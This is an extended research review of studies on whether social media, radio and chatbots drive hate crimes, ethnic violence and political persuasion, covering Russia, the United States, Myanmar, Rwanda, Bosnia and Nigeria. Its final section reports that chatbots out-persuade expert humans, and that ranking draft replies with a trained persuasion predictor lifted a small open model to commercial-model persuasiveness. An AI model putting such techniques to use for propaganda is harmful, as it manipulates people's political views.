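Some evidence suggests that Trump's tweets triggered hate crimes against Muslims. After his campaign began, these crimes tended to rise in the days after he tweeted about Islam or Muslims. A terrorist attack could have prompted both the tweets and the crimes, so Müller and Schwarz used his golf outings as an instrument for his tweets about Muslims. In 2017 he tweeted about Muslims more than twice as often on days when he played golf, though his total number of tweets was about the same. Hate crimes rose about two days later.

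Müller and Schwarz rightly call this part of their work only suggestive. It covers one year, in which they counted only 34 negative tweets about Muslims. The estimate based on golf days is also about 18 times as large as the ordinary correlation between tweets and hate crimes. The cable news channels mentioned Muslims more often after the tweets, so some attackers may have been reacting to television. If the effect is real, a delay of two days is more consistent with the tweets triggering attacks than with them gradually changing people's minds.

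### Hostility that people hide

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 4,447 internet users in 124 Russian cities in the summer of 2018 to find out whether VK had changed what ordinary people thought. Many people won't tell a stranger that they dislike an ethnic group, so the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people admit an opinion without anyone knowing they hold it.

The researchers randomly split respondents into two halves and asked each person only how many statements on a list they agreed with. One half saw four harmless statements, such as one about wanting Russia to have a high standard of living. The other half saw the same four and a fifth: "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." People with the longer list agreed with about 0.38 more statements on average. The fifth statement must account for the difference, so about 38% of people agreed with it. When the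 researchers asked directly, 33% admitted the feeling.

According to the list experiment, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people with xenophobic feelings by 9.5 percentage points, but the share who openly admitted these feelings did not rise. The estimated increase was larger for young people and for those without a degree, though these differences could be due to chance.

Bursztyn and colleagues treat the gap between hidden and admitted hostility as a measure of stigma, and 10% more VK users widened it by about 11 points. In their explanation, social media makes opinions more extreme in both directions, which produces more xenophobes but also more people who strongly disapprove of them, so xenophobes keep quiet. If VK had led people to think that their neighbours accepted hatred, the gap should have narrowed. However, the measure of stigma is calculated by subtracting admitted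 hostility from hidden hostility, so it is not independent evidence. If the list experiment overstates hidden hostility in a city, it will overstate stigma there too.

The Russian study offers the most direct evidence for the persuasion route among the studies that compare places, because it measures people's feelings as well as attacks. Its findings differ from those of the German survey, which found no change in attitudes after platforms removed more hate. Perhaps years of exposure make people more hostile, and removing some posts for a few months does not reverse this. The German survey also relied on direct questions, which the Russian results suggest can miss hidden hostility.

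But the size of the Russian estimate is hard to believe. In 2011 VK's 55 million users made up about 38% of Russia's population. If a city's share rose by a tenth, from 38% to about 42%, it would have four more VK users per hundred people, but the estimate implies that it would also have over nine more people per hundred who dislike some ethnic group. The estimate is probably too high, though new users could have influenced relatives who never joined. The median city had only 39 respondents, or about 20 for each list. If two of the 20 people with the long list had each counted one more statement, the city's estimate would have risen by ten points. The researchers report that the result excludes zero at the 90% confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95%.

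### Feeds without a ranking algorithm

A ranking algorithm probably contributed little to the increase in Russian hate crimes. VK says it introduced its "smart" news feed in 2016, after the period the crime data cover. When VK extended the feed to its phone apps, it said the software moved the most relevant posts up, judging relevance by likes, comments, viewing time and similar signals. An archived Wikipedia article, *VK (service)*, describes an earlierope feed that showed all news by default, with an optional "most interesting" setting, but doesn't say when that setting was added. Some users may therefore have had a simple form of ranking before 2016, and VK may have used software to suggest friends or groups. But most people seem to have read posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, without engagement ranking.

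By the time of the 2018 survey, VK's smart feed had existed for about two years. VK reported soon after the launch that more than half of its users had switched it on. Ranking could therefore have added to the hidden hostility, but the survey can't isolate its effect because it compares cities with more and fewer VK users, rather than people with different feeds.

Twitter changed its feed during the period the American study covers. MacRumors' *Instagram Will Shift From Chronological to Algorithm-Based Feed* (March 2016) mentions that Twitter had announced a move to an algorithm-based feed. In 2015, hate crimes had already increased more in counties with more Twitter users, so the new feed can't have started this difference. It may have contributed in 2016 and 2017, but Müller and Schwarz did not try to separate the periods before and after the change.

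Both studies therefore test the access claim. If their findings are right, a social network can raise hate crime just by letting people find each other and pass messages on, even if it doesn't rank posts by engagement.

### Facebook and organised violence in Myanmar

Most of the attackers in Russia and the United States acted on their own initiative. In Myanmar, the army carried out much of the violence. Studies of Facebook's effect there have reached different conclusions.

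Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, used mobile phone coverage in Myanmar to measure access to Facebook, since most people there went online by phone and mainly through the Facebook app. She found no association between access and the probability or intensity of ethnic conflict, except in the Rohingya crisis, where suggestive evidence showed that conflict was slightly more likely in places with access.

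The 2021 draft of *When Facebook Is the Internet* reported that access to Facebook had reduced conflict on average. Her estimate changed to no effect in the later version, so it probably depends on how she set up the analysis. Both versions report tentative signs of escalation where ethnic tension was highest.

The null result does not contradict the investigators who blamed Facebook for contributing to the expulsion of the Rohingya. The army airlifted soldiers into Rakhine from other parts of the country, so we can learn little about what they had read from whether the villages they burned had coverage. If hateful posts influenced the army by winning it support across the country, comparing places with and without coverage would miss that too. Myanmar's army has also fought ethnic armed groups for decades, and those battles could hide a change in the number of smaller attacks by civilians.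 But if Facebook had turned large numbers of civilians against their neighbours, there would probably have been more violence in the places it had reached.

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, people used Facebook to organise protests, and six weeks later the army ordered phone companies to block mobile data throughout the country. The economist Alexander Fertig compared townships where many people had mobile internet with townships where few did, because the shutdown cut off more people in the well-connected ones. *Technology of liberation or control?* reports that protests fell by about 25% overall, and by a further 8–9% for every additional 10,000 people with a connection. Fertig found no such effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

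This suggests that Facebook helped gather crowds but that the people doing the killing didn't need it, since soldiers have orders and radios. Like the German outages, the shutdown tests the access claim, not the ranking claim. The army was also suppressing protests by force in the same weeks. If it was harshest in well-connected towns, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the shutdown.

Later shutdowns no longer reduced protests. Fertig attributes this to people having stopped discussing politics on Facebook by then, because the army was arresting them for it. IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary from a research organisation that supported the project, also reports that places with more internet access had more political violence over the long run. The shutdown can't explain that pattern, and well-connected places may differ in other ways that make fighting more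 likely. Fertig (2026) still lists the study as a working paper.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda, propaganda spread by radio, with no recommender system involved. The station RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993, backed by powerful members of the Hutu majority. After extremists took control of the government in April 1994, the station in effect became a government outlet. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to kill them. At least 500,000 Tutsis died before rebels ended the genocide in July 1994.

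Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill can block a radio signal, so one village may receive a station clearly while its neighbour behind a ridge receives almost nothing. He calculated how much of each village was covered by RTLM, a station that called for genocide, and compared this with the number of residents the authorities later prosecuted for violence. Participation was 12–13% higher for each additional standard deviation of coverage. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so owning a radio or living on high ground does not easily explain the result.

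Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide, or 10% of the total. The authorities prosecuted about 77,000 people as members or accomplices of militias and similar groups. He attributes 22,000 of them to RTLM, 6,000 because their own village received the station and 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. The remaining 29,000 people he attributes to RTLM would be among the 432,000 who took part outside such groups. RTLM would then explain nearly 30% of participation in the militias but only about 7% of participation by ordinary civilians.

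The large effect on neighbouring villages suggests that much of the influence passed from person to person. Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. A study that compared only individual listeners with non-listeners would have missed most of the effect on the militias.

Besides spreading hatred, RTLM's broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. A man who had long wanted his Tutsi neighbour's land could learn from the radio that it was now safe to take it, even if the broadcasts did not make him hate Tutsis any more than before. This information was persuasive because it came from people who controlled the army and the courts. An anonymous account or a chatbot could make the same promise, but it would have no power to protect anyone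 from punishment.

Gordon Danning disputes the estimate in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, an article for the free-speech group FIRE. He argues that radio reception is a poor guide to how many people listened. Rwandans often listened in groups where the signal was good, and many worked on high slopes. One militia member used to listen to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climb down to tell others what he had heard. A village with reception in only a fifth of its area might therefore have had many more listeners than that figure suggests.

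This criticism of the measure is fair, but it does not explain the result. As with the Nutella measure in Germany, random errors would make a real effect look smaller, not create a false one.

Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict which places had the most violence, and found that leaving it out made almost no difference to the predictions. A real cause can fail this test, though. A drug that prevents one heart attack in ten is valuable, but knowing who takes it hardly helps a doctor predict who will have a heart attack, because age and smoking matter much more. If RTLM caused a tenth of the violence, a model that left out radio reception might predict almost as well.

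Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, questions the use of Rwanda as a textbook case of hate speech causing genocide. He argues that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already under way. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out, this argument is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. The estimate measures RTLM's effect during a civil war and a government-organised genocide, so it does not show what the same broadcasts would have done in a country at peace.

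### Prior hostility and who did the attacking

| Study | What differed between places | Who attacked | Effect of more exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursztyn and colleagues, Russia | Use of VK | Individuals and small groups | More hate crime in the most nationalist cities; none detected in the least nationalist |
| Müller and Schwarz, United States | Use of Twitter | Mostly individuals | More anti-Muslim hate crime after mid-2015, in counties with organised hate groups |
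| Tähtinen, Myanmar | Mobile coverage | The army, armed groups and civilians | None detected, except a weak sign in the Rohingya crisis |
| Fertig, Myanmar | Loss of mobile internet in 2021 | Mainly the army and its opponents | Shutdown reduced protests but not violence |
| Yanagizawa-Drott, Rwanda | Reception of RTLM | State-backed militias and civilians | More participation, especially in militias |

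The studies of Russia and the United States both found that social media raised violence mainly where people were already hostile. Among American counties with at least one hate group, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism, those with many Twitter users had a larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after 2015. In counties without a hate group, Twitter use made no visible difference. The weak exception in Myanmar fits this pattern, and Rwanda was already at war, with a mostly Hutu army fighting mostly Tutsi rebels.

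The results are compatible with social media influencing people in peaceful places too. Suppose that only people whose hostility passes a certain threshold commit attacks, and that hostility follows a bell curve in each city. The average resident of City A is three standard deviations below the threshold, and the average resident of City B is two below it. If social media makes everyone in both cities more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 5 more people in every 10,000 pass the threshold in City A, and about 60 do in City B. Social media persuaded people equally in both cities, but City B has about twelve times as many new potential attackers per resident.

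A researcher who counted attacks might find an effect only in City B. The Russian and American studies would show the same pattern because they used the logarithm of one plus the number of crimes, which, like the measure in the study of the German law, does not track percentage changes when crimes are rare. Prior hostility therefore helps predict where extra attacks will happen, but it doesn't show whether social media changed people's minds or only gave hostile people a reason or an opportunity to act.

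The results also depend on who the attackers are. In Russia and the United States they probably lived near their victims, so local use of the platform is a reasonable measure of what they might have seen. In Rwanda, too, killers and victims often came from the same village. Local use is a poor measure for soldiers sent from another region, which may be one reason the Myanmar studies found so little. Another difference is that an army attacks when its commanders decide to, and a hateful post in one township will rarely affect that decision. Rwanda's government was behind the killing there too, but it needed large numbers of civilians to take part, and radio helped to recruit them.

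### Small numbers and missing studies

Most of these comparisons rest on few attacks. The 625 Russian cities had 1,721 recorded victims in nine years, an average of fewer than three per city. In the United States, the number of anti-Muslim hate crimes did not change in most counties. The Rwandan comparison is the exception, with more than 500,000 prosecutions.

Small numbers are more misleading if journals prefer striking results. Suppose a platform raises attacks by 10%, and many teams study it, each with a standard error of 15 percentage points (roughly, the amount by which chance tends to shift an estimate). By the usual standard, a team can report a clear increase only if its estimate is above 1.96 × 15, or about 29%. About one team in ten would get such a result. If only these teams published, the published estimates would average about 36%, more than three times the true effect.

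With so few studies, we can't easily tell whether this has happened here. Tähtinen's *When Facebook Is the Internet* reported a null result on Myanmar and appeared in *World Development*, so a null result on a famous case can get published. But a null result on Myanmar is surprising, and an editor might be less interested in one about a little-known platform in a country that nobody had accused it of harming. The direction of the Russian and American findings is therefore safer to trust than their size.

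Selection could also have produced the finding about prior hostility. A researcher who finds no average effect can divide the places by income, age, religion and politics until one group shows an effect. Bursztyn and colleagues found no clear average effect, but they present the role of prior hostility as a prediction of their theory. Müller and Schwarz found a similar pattern in another country, using hate groups and past hate crimes instead of votes. Two teams are unlikely to have found the same pattern by chance, though both may have searched for it.

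## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Randomised experiments that change only which posts people see, and in what order, can isolate the effect of ranking, which studies of outages, cities and counties can't separate from the effects of the rest of the platform. However, these experiments measure opinions and feelings instead of attacks.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics ran a series of experiments with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, describes the best known. The researchers gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer posts that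 were uncivil or contained slurs.

Participants' political attitudes did not measurably change over the three months of the study, and neither did their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Other experiments in the series limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of all four experiments as robust null effects. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, introduced the findings by suggesting that the algorithm might not be to blame for polarisation.

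Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. If the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual, the experiment may have understated the normal effects of ranking. The researchers also only removed ranking from the feeds of people who were used to it, so the experiment does not show what happens when people used to a chronological feed start using a ranked one.

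### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could therefore test the effects of switching from either feed to the other without the company's help, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were already on the default ranked feed, and the rest were on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

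| Share of people who | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Stayed on ranked feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

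People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed gave more conservative answers than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had almost no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on people's party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

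The finding about switching the algorithm on comes from a fairly small group of 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, about 600 for each assigned feed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The finding about switching it off is more precise because it comes from the other 3,759 people. The published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, so switching the algorithm off is very unlikely to reverse a shift of 0.12 SD.

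People in this sample who had chosen a chronological feed were slightly older than the others, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait could still explain it. For example, someone who changes a default setting because they like to be in control may also react differently to a ranked feed.

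Mainly Republicans and independents seem to have shifted, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference, but if it is real, the algorithm mostly pushed people further in a direction they already leaned.

### How followed accounts make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. The algorithm also favoured conservative posts, which were 20% more common in the ranked feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more common.

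People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed switches to the ranked one, which shows her an activist she had never heard of. She enjoys his posts and follows him. If she later switches back, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone she follows. A researcher who compared her two feeds at that point would underestimate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm has already affected both.

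The data support this account. After seven weeks, the researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed contained, or would have contained if the person was assigned to the ranked feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. The comparison is rough because only 599 participants across the whole experiment ran the extension at the end.

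By 2020, Facebook's ranking had had years to influence which pages and groups people followed, and the chronological feed in the Meta experiment kept showing them posts from those sources. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing the ranking for three months does not change the politics of long-time users, but much weaker evidence that the ranking never affected them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* had already raised the same problem with its own audit of Twitter, which used the chronological timeline as a baseline.

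Followed accounts may not be the whole explanation, though. People persuaded by a post may still agree with it months later, even if nothing reinforces it. Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithm off again for the people who had just started using it, so they can't tell these possibilities apart. Followed accounts also don't easily explain why attitudes did not change in the Meta experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources, since people tend to follow sources they agree with. Facebook in 2020 may also have had less political influence than X in 2023, because much of a Facebook feed comes from friends and relatives.

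In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right*, an article from the university of one of the researchers, Costa asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. The survey answers suggest the effect may level off. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held much the same views as people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% of those who switched and 41.0% of the long-term users lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president. The two groups differ in other ways, so this is only a hint, but it gives no sign that opinions keep moving for years.

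In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says he thinks the experiment's effect came from engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. That distinction matters for judging what X intended, but the persuasion route requires only that content changed people's views, intentionally or not. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that ranking can change minds, and even a small average shift may matter across a whole electorate. But the views that changed were about policy and current events, and a person can want less immigration without wanting to hurt immigrants.

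### Moving hostile posts up or down

Ranking might lead to violence more directly if it made people hate the other side. The Twitter audit found 0.24 SD more animosity in the ranked timeline, and its 806 participants also reported how they felt after each tweet. The tweets the algorithm chose made them feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. Of the emotions in political tweets, the algorithm amplified anger by far the most. Users did not seem to want this, since they rated the political tweets in their ranked timeline lower than those in the chronological one.

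The researchers also built a third timeline for each person from the tweets they said they most wanted to see. It contained less animosity than the ranked timeline, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline. A platform that gave people what they say they want might therefore still show them plenty of hostility towards their opponents.

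These were reactions to single tweets, and they may have faded within the hour. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether a week of such posts has a longer-lasting effect. They recruited 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded.

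An LLM scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For some participants, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For others, it inserted more of these posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the number by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

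After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with three to four years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. But both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100, but these changes had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

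Moving hostile posts up the feed and moving them down both had an effect here, unlike the two directions tested by Gauthier and colleagues. This is probably because the extension pushed down all hostile posts, including those by people the user followed, which a chronological feed would still show. The extension's focus on hostile posts may also explain why only Piccardi and colleagues found a change in hostility, since switching on X's whole algorithm brings in more hostile posts but also more entertainment and much else.

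Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment and asked about violence as well. From September 2024 to early 2025, they used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- Moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning.
- Doing the same, while also moving down insults, threats and moral outrage.
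- Replacing political posts with ones that an LLM expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Replacing political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- Adding news from reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed what people read on their phones.

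The researchers measured support for violence by asking whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and how far violence is justified to achieve political goals. The new rankings did not reduce support for violence. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.020 SD (95% interval about −0.015 to +0.055), so there may well have been no change. A fall as large as the one in hostility would lie just outside that interval.

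They also asked participants how far they thought the other party's supporters would justify violence, and again found no clear change. This is only a partial test of the norm route. A question about the participant's own side would have been a better test, because a potential attacker probably cares more about what his own side will tolerate than about what the other side will.

### The path to extreme videos on YouTube

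Several audits have tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extremist videos. They found that people often reached extremist channels in other ways, according to the research review in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. One audit, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), gives its finding in its title: *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. By this account, many of the viewers were already resentful and went looking for the videos.

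Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They built programs that copied a real person's viewing history and then followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the programs went on to watch videos that were less partisan than those watched by the people they had copied, the opposite of what would be expected if the recommendations were pulling people towards extremes.

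These audits are good evidence that YouTube doesn't routinely turn moderate viewers into extremists. But they came after YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so they can't show what the earlier software did. The finding about subscriptions also has the same weakness as the Meta experiment. A viewer may have subscribed to an extremist channel because YouTube once recommended it, but an audit that started later would count each visit to the channel as the viewer's own choice.

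### Experiments in Bosnia and Nigeria

Few researchers have run such experiments in countries with a history of ethnic violence. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues did so in Bosnia and Herzegovina for *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021). They paid Facebook users there to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, when posts about the war are common.

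People who left Facebook for a week reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a person's home area was, possibly because people in segregated towns rarely meet members of other groups offline, so leaving Facebook cuts off some friendly contact along with the hostile posts.

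In the United States, by contrast, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Both experiments removed the whole platform, so they test the effect of access to social media, not the effect of how it ranks posts. The Bosnian result is from a single week, but it gives reason to doubt that social media makes people more hostile in every divided society.

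*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Nigeria, where tension between ethnic groups is also high. The researchers identified 73,136 X users who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. For 20 weeks, they used X's advertising system to add a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities discouraging ethnic hate to some of these users' feeds.

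Users assigned to see the video posted or shared 2.5% less hate than the control group. They also posted 4.6% less overall, so they may have been using X less. Hate fell by 3.2% among the half of users whose earlier posts had been less hateful, but the researchers could not detect a change among the more hateful half. The video may still have reduced hate among these users, who matter most for violence, but the average for the whole sample is weak evidence that it did.

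People who never saw the video also shared an account's hateful posts less when many of that account's usual resharers were in the group assigned to see it. Jahani and colleagues think this happened because X's ranking made posts less visible to everyone when they attracted fewer shares. If so, the ranking had been giving hateful posts extra reach because people shared them. This is indirect evidence for the ranking claim, though it concerns the spread of hate, not attacks.

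### Between a survey answer and an attack

Most of these experiments measured how Americans felt about politics after a few weeks. Disliking the other party is very different from attacking its supporters, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking the two. Their own experiment fits that view, since hostility fell slightly but support for violence did not. An American Democrat's dislike of Republicans may also be a poor guide to how people in Myanmar or Ethiopia feel about a group they have fought in living memory.

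The people most likely to commit violence are probably missing from the samples. Stray and colleagues screened about 255,000 people to find their 9,386 participants, each of whom agreed to let university researchers record what they saw and did on social media. Someone planning violence is unlikely to agree to that for ten dollars. Gauthier and colleagues recruited from a polling firm's panel, whose members are used to answering questions about their opinions. If ranking makes a few isolated people much more extreme, neither sample is likely to include them.

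The experiments may also have been too short. Seven weeks is long enough to change an opinion about a news story, but radicalisation may take years. The surveys can miss brief effects too. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, the extra anger appeared while people were reading their feeds and was gone by the end of the experiment. This is consistent with the trigger route, since someone who is already hostile may need to be angry for only one evening to become violent.

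These experiments are worst at testing coordination. To form a group, several people in the same area have to see the same posts and find one another, but most of the experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. The Nigerian experiment did assign whole clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another, but it measured hateful posts, not whether users organised. A ranking algorithm that made it easier to form a group could increase attacks without changing anyone's survey answers about their feelings.

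## Randomised experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Researchers can test persuasion more directly with chatbots than with feeds. They can tell a chatbot what to argue for and then measure whether people come to agree, whereas an experiment on a feed depends on whatever other people have posted.

In most of these trials, participants first rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group spends several minutes exchanging typed messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The control group chats about something unrelated or doesn't chat at all. Everyone then rates the statement again.

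Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the treatment group finishes at 56 and the control group at 47. The treatment group rose by 11 points and the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 9 points. This average doesn't show how the effect was spread across people. Persuasion may have moved everyone by 9 points, or it may have moved one person in five by 45 points and the others not at all.

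### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, run by a team from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain, using 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people's views by 9.4 points on average.

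A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word text it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the chatbots more persuasive.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
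| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o with its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies with sending the first | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence with telling it only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person with giving it none | 0.4 |

Bigger models were clearly more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them must come mainly from what OpenAI did after the initial training. That gap is slightly larger than the gain the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

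The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest prediction. Burtell and Woodside had expected this technique to give machines an advantage over people. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. This made Llama as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, though it is small enough to run on a laptop. Someone who wanted to spread propaganda could therefore do without a commercial model and its safeguards.

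Personalisation helped much less than many people feared. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* gives the usual reasoning, that tailored messages work better and LLMs remove the labour of profiling people and writing to each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages, using information such as a person's age, party and reasons for their view, and none added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results support Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about tailoring. However, a chatbot already adapts to people by answering what they have just typed, and the trials show only that giving it more information about them beforehand adds little.

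Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the 41% figure. The larger trials are probably more reliable, since they found the same advantage for a second model, GPT-4.5.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Whether a shift of 9 points is large depends on what a skilled person could achieve in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials that tested this, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain discussed one of ten policy proposals with either an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell them which. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

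The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to take part.

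| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI models also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

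For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how much they had persuaded each person and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages had a much larger effect than coaching the humans. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

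The fourth trial tested behaviour. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. A conversation with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The donations show that a chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they tell a survey. But giving away part of a small bonus costs little, and most people already approve of helping children. The canvassers also had to type, so they could not use their faces or voices, and the software did not let them paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

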